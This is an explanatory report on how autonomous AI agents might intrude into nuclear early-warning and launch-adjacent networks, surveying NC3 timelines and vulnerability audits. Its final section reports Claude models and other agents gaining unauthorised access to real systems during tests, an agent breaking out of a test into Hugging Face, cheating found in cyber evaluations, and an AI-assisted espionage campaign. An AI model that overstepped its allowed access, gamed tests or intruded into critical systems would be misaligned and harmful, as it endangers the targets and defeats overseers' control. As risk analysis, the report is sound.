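# Cyber intrusion by autonomous AI agents into early-warning and launch-adjacent systems

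## What are early-warning and launch-adjacent systems, and why would breaking into them matter?

Early-warning systems are the satellites, radars and processing centres that detect missile launches and report them to a country's leaders. They are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond, and send orders to nuclear forces. Only a small part of NC3 can order a launch. Most of the rest is launch-adjacent, meaning that it informs launch decisions, carries orders or supports nuclear forces. Early-warning systems are the best-known example, and others include communications satellites and the computers that track missile maintenance.

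The worry that somebody might break into such systems is about as old as home computing. Ronald Reagan reportedly asked his advisers pointed questions about it after watching the 1983 film *WarGames*, according to *On the Precipice*, a study of American NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists (Hays, 2026). The newer worry is that the intruder could be an AI agent, which is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and computers, with little or no human direction between steps. Given a bug report, for example, an agent might find the fault, write a repair, run the tests, and start again if they fail. It could use the same persistence for intrusion, which means gaining unauthorised access to a computer system to spy, alter data or stop the system working. An agent inside a warning network could not fire anything, but it could change or remove the information a president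 uses to decide whether to fire.

The United States has published far more about its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) than other nuclear powers have, so most of what outsiders know concerns the American system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that it comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, spread across several armed services and commands. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) puts the Air Force's share alone at more than 100. The total depends on which systems are counted. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, writes that a "staggering number" of ordinary military networks and sensors feed into the nuclear ones, or could.

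Shanahan also distinguishes NC3 from nuclear command and control (NC2). In American doctrine, NC2 is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, and NC3 is the equipment, people and procedures that make this possible. An intruder can therefore break into NC3 equipment without gaining any of the president's authority.

### One warning, from launch to order

When a country launches a ballistic missile, satellites in the US Space Force's Space-Based Infrared System detect the heat of the rocket's exhaust almost at once. Ground stations process the satellite data and send the results to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian organisation in Colorado; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a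 report on who can order a nuclear launch and how, gives the fullest public account of this chain.

At this point the warning is only a hot spot on a sensor. A 2011 STRATCOM instruction divides the work of turning it into a usable report into detection, discrimination and notification. The Nautilus Institute obtained the instruction in redacted form, and newer rules may have replaced it. Detection means picking out a launch against background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out, from the missile's heading and location, whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means passing the result to command centres. According to a passage quoted in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

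To catch such errors, the United States relies on dual phenomenology, which means confirming a missile warning with two independent sensors that use different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect heat, while ground radars bounce radio waves off the missile. Glare that triggers a false alarm in a heat sensor returns no radar echo, so when satellite and radar agree, something is very probably in flight. The radars have a range of about 3,000 miles and could detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started, then track it to estimate where it will land. After false alarms in 1979 and 1980, the Defense Department issued guidance on using two independent sources, as Hays recounts.

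Warning crews give their commanders an early judgement of how confident they are that an attack is under way, without waiting for the radars. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that consultation then moves up from advisers to more senior people and finally to the president. In a massive surprise attack, the duty commanders would probably bring in the president straight away. They are also more likely to call the president if other intelligence supports the warning, and especially if the United States is already in a crisis with the country concerned. Because that intelligence can affect whether the president is called, intelligence networks are launch-adjacent too, even those that play no part in tracking missiles.

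Only the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. A military aide carries a briefcase with a menu of prepared strike options, though the president can also choose to wait. To give an order, the president uses a code on a card to prove their identity to the Pentagon command centre. The centre turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text of about 150 characters, and sends it by several radio and satellite routes at once. Launch crews compare its codes with sealed ones in their own safes before they act. An intruder who broke into a warning centre would still be far from able to launch, because even convincing false sensor data does not contain an authenticated order.

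### The minutes available

A land-based missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to a Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, and one from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that. For the president to retaliate before the first warheads land, every step from detecting the attack to launching a response has to fit within that time. Estimates for the individual steps come from the same paper, from Knight-Boyle and from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear risk.

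| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Almost at once (Knight-Boyle) |
| Radars detect an intercontinental missile | About 10 minutes after launch (Knight-Boyle) |
| Command centre sends the president's order | About 1 minute (Knight-Boyle) |
| US land-based missiles launch | 2 minutes (Nuclear Threat Initiative) |
| US submarine missiles launch | 12 minutes (Nuclear Threat Initiative) or 15 (Knight-Boyle) |
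| Russian land-based missile arrives | Around 30 minutes after launch (Congressional Research Service) |

If a president insists on radar confirmation, ten of the thirty minutes pass before the radars report anything. Sending the order and launching land-based missiles takes about three more. That leaves at most seventeen minutes to assess the data, gather the advisers, move the president to safety, explain the options and choose one. The president would have only a fraction of that time to choose. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at less than ten minutes, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which deducts the time spent ruling out a false alarm, puts it at two or three at best. The estimates probably differ because of different guesses about how long the assessment and briefing would take.

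The hurry comes from use-or-lose pressure, the incentive to use nuclear weapons early for fear that an enemy is about to destroy or disable them. American land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, and a president who waits for the incoming warheads to land may lose many of them. Submarines hidden at sea are much safer, and bombers can take off early in a crisis. The option of firing on the strength of sensor data, before anything has exploded, usually goes by the name of launch on warning. (Usage varies: the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls this "launch under attack", a term that Hays keeps for firing after the first detonations.)

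A president is not obliged to launch on warning, and analysts disagree about how dangerous the option is. Critics point to the false warnings of the Cold War and argue that removing the option would make a president wait for better information. Defenders reply that a president can already wait, and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2015), a think tank, agrees with the defenders in part, saying that no sensible head of state would launch on warning of one missile or a few. Yet both Russia and the United States still plan for launch on warning against a massive attack, and the risk of a wrong decision is greatest when tension is already high. Hays begins his imagined first strike in such a crisis, with NATO finding intruders in its command networks while American satellites detect heat signatures that nobody can fully interpret.

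### Russia, China and the limits of the record

Moscow has traditionally put less weight on the warning itself. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) reconstructs the Soviet procedure mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no documents on accidents exist. In peacetime, the combat systems were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. If there was an alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a call among the top leaders, who could issue a "preliminary command" that opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

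Geography was one reason for the wait. The Soviet Union had no radars stationed far forward, so it would have detected incoming missiles late, and its satellites could help confirm an attack but would add hardly any warning time. Soviet planners also expected enough weapons to survive an attack, and a leadership that believed this would have little reason to fire early. The assumption in one document was that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

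It is uncertain whether Russia still follows the same procedure. In its 2020 doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were heading for its territory or its allies', and in 2024 it added the massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig takes this as a clear sign that launch on warning is possible. He also thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, and that the basic procedure has probably not changed. If so, a false alarm could fairly easily lead to a preliminary command in Moscow, but much less easily to a launch.

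Less is known about NC3 in China and North Korea than in the United States, so claims about how an intrusion would look from Beijing or Pyongyang rest on thinner evidence. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, China is adding twenty-first-century technology to a system that is much simpler than the American one and has less decades-old equipment. The same report describes North Korea's arrangements as hard to assess at all.

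### What an intruder could do without the power to launch

Presidents and their advisers learn of a missile attack only through sensors, networks and analysts, so a change anywhere along that chain can change the decision they believe they face. Hays says a modern NC3 system must guarantee the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its data. Interference can damage any of these, with quite different consequences.

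An intruder who copies plans or technical details breaches confidentiality but leaves the systems working, so nothing changes on a president's screen. The trouble starts when defenders discover the intrusion, because they cannot readily tell whether the intruder was only gathering information or preparing something worse.

Altering data breaks its integrity. The obvious case is a spoofed warning, a false warning that someone creates by deliberately feeding false data into a warning system. Tampering might also hide a real launch or misstate its size. Dual phenomenology gives some protection, since a second, independent sensor should contradict the false reading. But it does not help if a president decides before the radars can report, which Knight-Boyle considers possible under the pressure of an alert.

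An attack on availability stops a service rather than falsifying its data. If a data link fails, commanders may have one source of information where they expected two, or fewer ways to reach their forces, and they then have to judge whether the cause is a fault or the start of an attack. In the American system, aircraft can take over from the fixed command centres, and crews can report by voice if the data lines fail. Even so, the Congressional Research Service reports that Pentagon officials have described an attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) during a conflict as highly escalatory.

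American planners require NC3 to ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Authenticating orders protects the "never" requirement. An intruder in a launch-adjacent system is more likely to damage the "always" requirement, or just leaders' confidence in it. A leader who doubts that an order will get through in an hour has a reason to send it now.

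Nuclear and conventional forces sometimes share sensors, satellites or networks. This sharing, called entanglement, makes it harder for an intruder to limit the harm, because harm to one force affects the other. For example, the United States certified the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites to carry nuclear orders, but Hays notes that they mostly carry conventional traffic. An intruder who wanted only to disrupt a conventional operation could end up interfering with a nuclear link.

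The infrared warning satellites are also entangled, because they supply both the national nuclear warning system and regional commanders. Short-range missiles arrive so fast that regional commanders accept more false reports to get warnings sooner, whereas nuclear warning has to be nearly free of error. Both depend on the same satellites and some of the same ground equipment, so Hayes warns that poor data or a cyber problem there could affect regional and nuclear warning at once.

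Entanglement is one way a limited act can cause inadvertent escalation, which is escalation that the actor did not intend. For example, a state might break into a shared communications network to track its rival's troop movements. The rival finds the intrusion, concludes that somebody is preparing to cut off its nuclear forces, and raises their alert level. If the intruder is an AI agent, it is harder to say whose intention counts, because the person who set the goal may never have chosen that network.

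### An agent from outside, and AI that a military installs

Much of the writing on AI and nuclear weapons is about AI that armed forces put into their own command systems, rather than AI that breaks into them from outside. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the tools already in place, each of which does one narrow job. Rule-based software identifies a launch and its trajectory from sensor data, then passes the result to human operators to validate. Other programs predict when equipment will fail, and at NORAD a tool called Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture. Planners have favoured software whose reasoning they can follow and verify.

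Shanahan, writing in the same month, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. The contradiction seems to come largely from different definitions of AI. Mishra and Reiner include the automation that has been part of nuclear operations for decades, while Shanahan means newer models, which he expects to arrive first in the systems around NC3, such as intelligence analysis. A leader might then act on a briefing without knowing that AI had shaped it. People also tend to trust machines too much under stress (automation bias).

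An agent that breaks in from outside is a separate problem, because the military whose network it has entered did not test it, did not set its limits and may not know that it is there. Several governments have promised to keep a human in control of nuclear launch decisions, but those promises cover a state's use of its own AI and don't ensure that the data this human sees is genuine. An intruder could also mislead the military's own AI. Hays and Shanahan both worry that an adversary might tamper with the data that an installed AI tool learns from or works on. A program meant to speed up a warning would then pass on the resulting error, and officers with only a few minutes to decide would be inclined to believe it.

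## What weaknesses in nuclear-related networks are on the public record?

Most of what the public knows about weaknesses in nuclear-related networks comes from American auditors, weapons testers and advisers, and from a few officials who talked to researchers. Confirmed break-ins are rare. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) wrote in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system, which they defined to include early-warning and communication systems. That could mean that no attack had succeeded, or that governments had kept successful attacks secret.

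The evidence ranges in strength from tests in which testers took control of a system, which demonstrate a weakness, to audits that found a required check never took place, which show only that there could be one.

### Two flaws known from interviews

In the earliest case, from the mid-1990s, the Pentagon discovered a flaw that could have let outsiders take control of a Navy radio transmitter in Maine. The transmitter sent launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher and a founder of the anti-nuclear group Global Zero, learned of the flaw from interviews with military officials. He described it in a 2017 *New York Times* article, which also ran in Gulf News as *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*.

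The discovery alarmed the Navy enough that it told submarine crews never to accept an unexpected launch order unless they could verify it through a second source. This protects against a false order even if someone gains control of a transmitter. It helps less if a genuine order never arrives, a risk the United States addresses by sending orders by several routes. Blair's account relies on unnamed officials' memories of events about twenty years earlier, and it describes the new procedure but no repair to the transmitter's network.

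Blair's other case began in 2010, when launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with fifty Minuteman missiles for nearly an hour. The Air Force soon traced the fault to a badly installed circuit card, but President Obama told investigators to keep looking for similar weaknesses. They found several, according to officials who took part. One could have let hackers shut down the missiles' flight guidance, which would have prevented an ordered launch, rather than caused an unauthorized one, for the days or weeks that repairs would take.

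Blair wrote that the Air Force had since fixed the Minuteman flaw. Outsiders cannot check this because the conclusions of the review, code-named Red Domino, remain classified, according to *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020), a study of the American land-based missile force.

### The Defense Science Board in 2013 and 2017

*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) is a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. A task force of 24 members studied the threat for 18 months and heard more than 50 briefings. It sorted attackers into six tiers. Those at the bottom use known weaknesses, those in the middle can discover new ones, and those in the top two tiers can spend billions of dollars and several years creating weaknesses in well-protected systems. The board put only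 a few countries in the top tiers, including the United States, China and Russia.

The Pentagon regularly checked its nuclear forces for reliability and readiness but, according to the task force, had not assessed most nuclear systems from end to end against a top-tier cyberattack. A 2007 Air Force study had only partly assessed this risk for land-based missiles. The task force said that "survivability" in nuclear planning had usually meant surviving a massive nuclear strike, including its electromagnetic pulse. It recommended extending the term to include surviving a top-tier cyberattack and wanted STRATCOM to be responsible for keeping NC3 available under such an attack.

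The task force had reasons to expect flaws, although the lack of an assessment does not prove that any exist. In military exercises, small Pentagon red teams (staff who play the attacker) used tools that anyone could download, and usually soon disrupted their opponents so badly that the organisers had to start again without the intrusion. Intruders had also compromised classified Pentagon networks in 2008. The exercises involved military forces in general, so they are only indirect evidence about nuclear networks, which may be better protected.

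The board still expected American deterrence to remain viable, but only because the few attackers who could threaten it were states with much to lose, and because the United States was confident it could identify whoever launched an attack on that scale. AI agents could weaken that argument if they gave smaller groups the skills of a top-tier state. The agents would not automatically give those groups the other advantages the board had in mind, such as years of preparation or the means to tamper with equipment before it is installed.

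According to Borja, a second board study in 2017 called for the "immediate establishment" of a programme to certify the cybersecurity of nuclear forces and NC3, and for a yearly assessment against a top-tier threat. The wording suggests that the Pentagon still had no such programme four years after the first warning. James Miller, who co-chaired the study, told senators that key strike systems had to work even after the most advanced cyberattack, which he called "not a simple task", Federal News Network reported. The board also advised against connecting new nuclear weapons systems to networks by default.

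Another of the board's studies covered the systems a president uses to command during a national crisis. Inside Defense reported that the board had "deep concerns" about their vulnerability to cyber and electronic attack by states and other groups, and wanted a more defensible design.

The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review gave a more confident assessment, describing NC3 as "assured and effective", though it accepted that other countries were putting considerable effort into cyber weapons and that the network needed better defences. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer replied that this could at best be true at one point in time. The two positions are closer than they look, because a network can work well every day without having been tested against the most capable attackers.

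### Warning satellites and message terminals

Borja's study also covers the public test record of two systems at the centre of NC3: the Space-Based Infrared System of warning satellites, and FAB-T, a family of ground and aircraft terminals that send and receive nuclear messages by satellite.

In tests of the terminals in 2015, some nuclear emergency messages did not arrive and others arrived corrupted. Hardware and software faults caused the failures, and no intruder was involved. A year later the programme was better at predicting such faults, but failures still prevented realistic tests. The episode matters for cybersecurity mainly because, when a terminal already loses messages on its own, an intruder's interference could be mistaken for an ordinary fault.

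Documents released in 2016 recorded that testers had found cybersecurity concerns with the American early-warning satellites. They also showed that nobody had ever completed a vulnerability assessment or a penetration test, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would. Most of the other test results are classified. These documents are the closest thing in the public record to a tested weakness in an American early-warning system, but they are about ten years old and too vague to establish whether an intruder could have created a false warning or hidden a real launch.

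Both systems came up again in a heavily redacted 2018 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog. The inspector general examined how Air Force Space Command guarded against sabotage through its suppliers and found that three programmes, including the warning satellites and the message terminals, had not followed some of the required procedures. Borja quotes the inspector general's conclusion that an adversary had "the opportunity" to compromise critical hardware and software, which is not evidence that anyone did so.

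### Weapon systems and missile-defence sites in 2018

The broadest public evidence from testing is in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO reviewed security tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapon systems still in development. Nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational testing in those years had flaws serious enough to threaten their missions.

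The test teams mostly used simple tools. In one case, two people needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. Another team could watch operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system. Several teams could copy, change or delete data. One team worked for weeks without anyone noticing.

GAO's examples also suggest how a crew might misread an intrusion. When testers briefly disabled one system, its military operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system correctly detected the intruders, but its warning was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. Crews in nuclear warning centres have different training and procedures, and would not necessarily do the same.

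One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and the next test team used uncorrected weaknesses to take control of the system. Officials blamed the failure to fix them on a contractor's error.

GAO thought the known weaknesses were probably a fraction of the total. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Short tests with simple tools are more likely to miss flaws than to exaggerate them. Some programme officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because testers received more information and access than a real attacker would have. The test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected this, pointing out that a real attacker would have far more time and money. The objection may still be fair for a particular result.

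The implications for nuclear networks are less clear because GAO kept the systems anonymous. According to Borja, its staff later confirmed that the sample included nuclear weapon systems but did not say which ones, so it may have included no warning or command system. The systems were also still in development, so their makers had a chance to correct the flaws before the armed forces began using them.

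In December 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general published another audit, of sites that manage ballistic missile defence systems and technical information about them. Over eight months, the auditors visited five of 104 sites. They found basic lapses in protecting classified data and securing servers, and some software flaws dating back to 1990 were still unrepaired. Euronews (2018) reported that the lapses left the United States vulnerable to missile attack, which is a large conclusion to draw from five unnamed sites in a heavily redacted report. The more direct risk is that somebody could steal technical information and use it to work out how to get past the defences.

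### The agency that makes the warheads

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, designs, produces and maintains American nuclear warheads. The Defense Department, not NNSA, is responsible for running the warning system and carrying launch orders, as well as for the missiles, submarines and aircraft, according to GAO's overview of nuclear modernisation. An intruder in NNSA's networks might steal secrets or delay production, but would not directly affect what a president sees during an alert.

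The Government Accountability Office has audited cybersecurity at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) more than once. In 2022 it found that NNSA had fully implemented four of six basic practices for its ordinary computer systems, including those it uses to design weapons. It also found that NNSA had no strategy for managing cyber risks to the technology inside the weapons, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*.

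HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* summarises the findings of a 2023 follow-up. NNSA estimated that it might have hundreds of thousands of computerised machines and industrial control systems across its sites, but it did not yet have a full list of them. It was having each site assess a single system or component as a learning exercise. Officials had no estimate of how many systems in the warheads themselves needed protection. They thought that today's warheads contained little technology at risk because of their age, but that the models due after 2030 might contain more. GAO still describes NNSA's efforts to identify and reduce these risks as in the early stages.

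In July 2025 hackers breached the US National Nuclear Security Administration during a wider campaign against Microsoft SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. An unnamed source told reporters that no sensitive or classified information was known to have leaked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025). Cyber Daily reported that the Energy Department's press secretary confirmed the breach and said it had affected only a small number of systems, all of which the department was restoring. The hackers therefore reached an office network for handling documents, and nothing in these accounts connects it to warheads, warning sensors or launch orders.

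That October, news outlets reported a breach at a more sensitive site, the Kansas City plant that makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, relaying an investigation by CSO Online, dates the intrusion to August. Eberly, in *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility*, puts it in July, which would make it part of the same wave. The attackers reportedly reached office systems but not the ones that control production. Months later it was still unclear who was responsible, and the suspects included Chinese state hackers and Russian criminals.

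Some security failures involve no outsider. In September 2025, the Department of Energy opened an investigation into the handling of classified information on unapproved computers at an NNSA laboratory in Santa Barbara, California (*Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC*, 2025). An October 2026 entry in the department's list of enforcement actions refers to classified information security violations at the same laboratory. This lapse in handling secrets is very different from a break-in to a warning network.

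### Missile defence, and the audit that is still pending

The Pentagon's independent weapons tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports every year on major programmes. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for the 2025 fiscal year lists cyberattack among the system's top five challenges, as the previous year's report did. Missile defence is a separate mission from nuclear warning, but both use the infrared warning satellites and five upgraded early-warning radars, so a weakness in the missile defence system could also be a weakness in nuclear warning. The system also includes interceptors, ships and regional batteries that have no part in nuclear warning, and the public report does not specify where the problems are.

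DOT&E's main complaint is that nobody has yet tested the whole system against cyberattack in rigorous, realistic conditions, with several parts working together and military operators at the controls. Such a test would show how an intrusion affects the mission, for instance whether another part of the system would catch bad data from one sensor before it reached a commander. The Missile Defense Agency has struggled to run tests on this scale because other tests overran, equipment was unavailable, and the agency decided that some parts could not be tested in their current form.

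In October 2024, testers assessed a long-range radar together with the network that links missile-defence sensors and weapons. In July 2025, they tested another radar model and the early-warning radar at Fylingdales in England. The Fylingdales test assumed attackers who already had authorised or physical access, so it could not show how well the radar would withstand a remote intruder. DOT&E's public report lists these tests but does not give their results. DOT&E promised more detail in a classified assessment due in February 2026.

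In January 2026, the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General announced its *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026), which is to assess how effectively the department has reduced cyber risks to "high-risk" NC3 systems. The office appears not to have published any findings by early December 2026.

Findings about weaknesses in nuclear networks may never be published in a readable form. In June 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General completed its *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which deals with command after a nuclear attack. The public can see the report's title and number, but the report is classified and has no redacted version. This secrecy is sensible, since a list of flaws would help attackers, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether a network has passed or failed its tests.

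### Britain, Russia, China, India and Pakistan

The published record outside the United States is much thinner. In Britain, critics objected that the Navy's newest aircraft carrier and its Trident nuclear missile submarines relied on a version of an outdated commercial operating system. They inferred the weakness from the software's age and had not tested a submarine. Their criticism gained weight after a 2017 ransomware outbreak disrupted organisations with old software. The Ministry of Defence replied that its systems were up to date and that the new carriers would not use that software once in service. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, recounts the exchange.

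Unal and Lewis reported that there was "very little information" about nuclear states other than the United States, and urged academics and civil society to press their own governments for more. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer limited the first phase of their project to American systems, and described it as an "unavoidable assumption" that other nuclear states face similar problems. The assumption is reasonable, since all of these countries use computers and buy parts, but it is not a finding about any particular network in Russia, China, India or Pakistan. Those countries may have older and simpler systems that give an intruder fewer openings, or weaker security that nobody has examined in public. Podvig's difficulty in finding documents on Soviet nuclear accidents suggests that researchers will not learn the answer soon, at least from Russian records.

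North Korea is a partial exception, because the information comes from reports of an attack. The United States reportedly got into parts of the country's missile programme and caused test launches to fail. Unal and Lewis cite this as an example of what is possible, but the reports concern missiles under test and are not evidence about North Korea's warning or command networks.

### How many findings concern warning or command?

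Fourteen findings in the American and British record are specific enough to categorise. Seven concern warning or command networks at least in part, three concern weapons or the submarines that carry them, and four concern the organisations and sites around them.

| Area | Finding | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or command | Submarine transmitter, mid-1990s | Interviews | Navy changed its procedures |
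| Warning or command | Most nuclear systems not fully assessed, 2013 | Expert review | Board called for certification in 2017 |
| Warning or command | President's crisis command systems | Expert review | Board recommended a stronger design |
| Warning or command | Nuclear message terminals, 2015 | Test | Failures continued the next year |
| Warning or command | Warning satellites, 2016 | Test documents | Most results classified |
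| Warning or command | Supplier checks for those satellites and terminals, 2018 | Audit | Heavily redacted |
| Warning or command (in part) | Missile defence, 2025 | Tester's annual report | Still a top-five challenge |
| Weapons | Minuteman guidance, after 2010 | Interviews | Fixed, according to Blair |
| Weapons | New weapon systems, some of them nuclear, 2012–17 | Tests | Repairs patchy |
| Weapons | British submarine software | Critics' inference | Ministry said systems were up to date |
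| Surroundings | Missile-defence sites, 2018 | Audit of 5 of 104 sites | Some flaws open since 1990 |
| Surroundings | NNSA's management of cyber risk, 2022–23 | Audits | Work still at an early stage |
| Surroundings | NNSA and its Kansas City plant, 2025 | Actual intrusion | Department restored affected systems |
| Surroundings | Classified data at an NNSA laboratory, 2025 | Official investigation | Violations listed in 2026 |

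The evidence on warning and command is weaker than the count of seven suggests. Only the transmitter case involves a specific flaw that would have given an outsider control over part of the command system, and the Navy responded to it about thirty years ago. No intruder caused the terminals to fail. The other five consist of missing tests, missing checks, and concerns whose details are secret. The one confirmed intrusion in the table reached office systems at the agency that makes warheads. Anyone who argues that an attacker could break into an American warning network today has to rely on how easily testers got into other military systems and how little realistic testing the warning network has had.

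## How good are AI agents at breaking into computer networks?

AI agents can now do some of the work, without human help, that human testers did when they broke into the Pentagon's weapon systems. In spring 2026, one agent took over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Agents have also found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It is much less clear how well they would do on a network where trained people are watching for intruders, because few public tests include defenders.

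The evidence comes from real intrusions, laboratory tests and counts of software flaws found by agents. Real intrusions show what agents have done to live systems, but seldom how well those systems were protected. Laboratory tests measure skill under known conditions, most of which are easier than those on a well-run network. Counts of flaws measure only agents' ability to find weaknesses, not their ability to exploit them undetected.

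### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a spying campaign that used Claude to try to hack into about 30 organisations around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, meaning individual steps such as mapping a network, getting in and sorting stolen data.

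That figure measures how people and software divided the work, not how often the attacks succeeded. Only a handful of the attacks succeeded. People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps. They also had to check Claude's results, which included passwords that did not work and public information presented as secret.

Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders normally use to confirm an attack. Several outside security researchers criticised this, and some doubted that the AI had done as much of the work as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic could read the attackers' exchanges with Claude, so it was well placed to know, but it also sells AI for cybersecurity. Its central claim, that a state's hackers handed most of their routine work to an agent, looks more plausible now, given what agents have since done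 in tests.

Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, links 37 numbered groups to a report on misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026. Misuse can include more than hacking, so the figure is not a count of break-ins.

### Tests that reached real systems

Some of the best-documented AI break-ins of 2026 were accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all four tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet.

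Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found a fourth from January 2026. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. These numbers can't be used to calculate a success rate, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

During a routine cyber test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, trying to reach a target through software or services that it relies on. In July 2026, agents also broke out of a test run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

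These incidents show that agents can get into live systems as well as simulated ones, even when no attacker has told them to. They are poor evidence of how agents would perform against strong defences, because the victims are not a representative sample of well-protected networks.

### Simulated networks

AISI's most demanding tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses built in. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network, and taking it over requires 32 steps in sequence. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. It took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

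AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing the full attack in AISI's results, most of which are averages over ten runs.

Another range, "Cooling Tower", includes operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI could draw no conclusion about its skill with industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. One simulated plant is a small sample, but unfamiliarity with industrial equipment is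 no longer enough to stop the best agents.

AISI also sets shorter tasks that each test a single skill. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them.

Some of these scores may be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A model that reaches the answer by an unintended shortcut has not necessarily shown the skill the task was meant to measure, although spotting a mistake in how a system is set up is also useful to an intruder.

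### How fast the skill is growing

AISI tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 per cent chance of completing cyber tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. The time horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one.

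Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI does not know whether their results reflect a new rate of progress or a one-time jump, partly because its tasks have become too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

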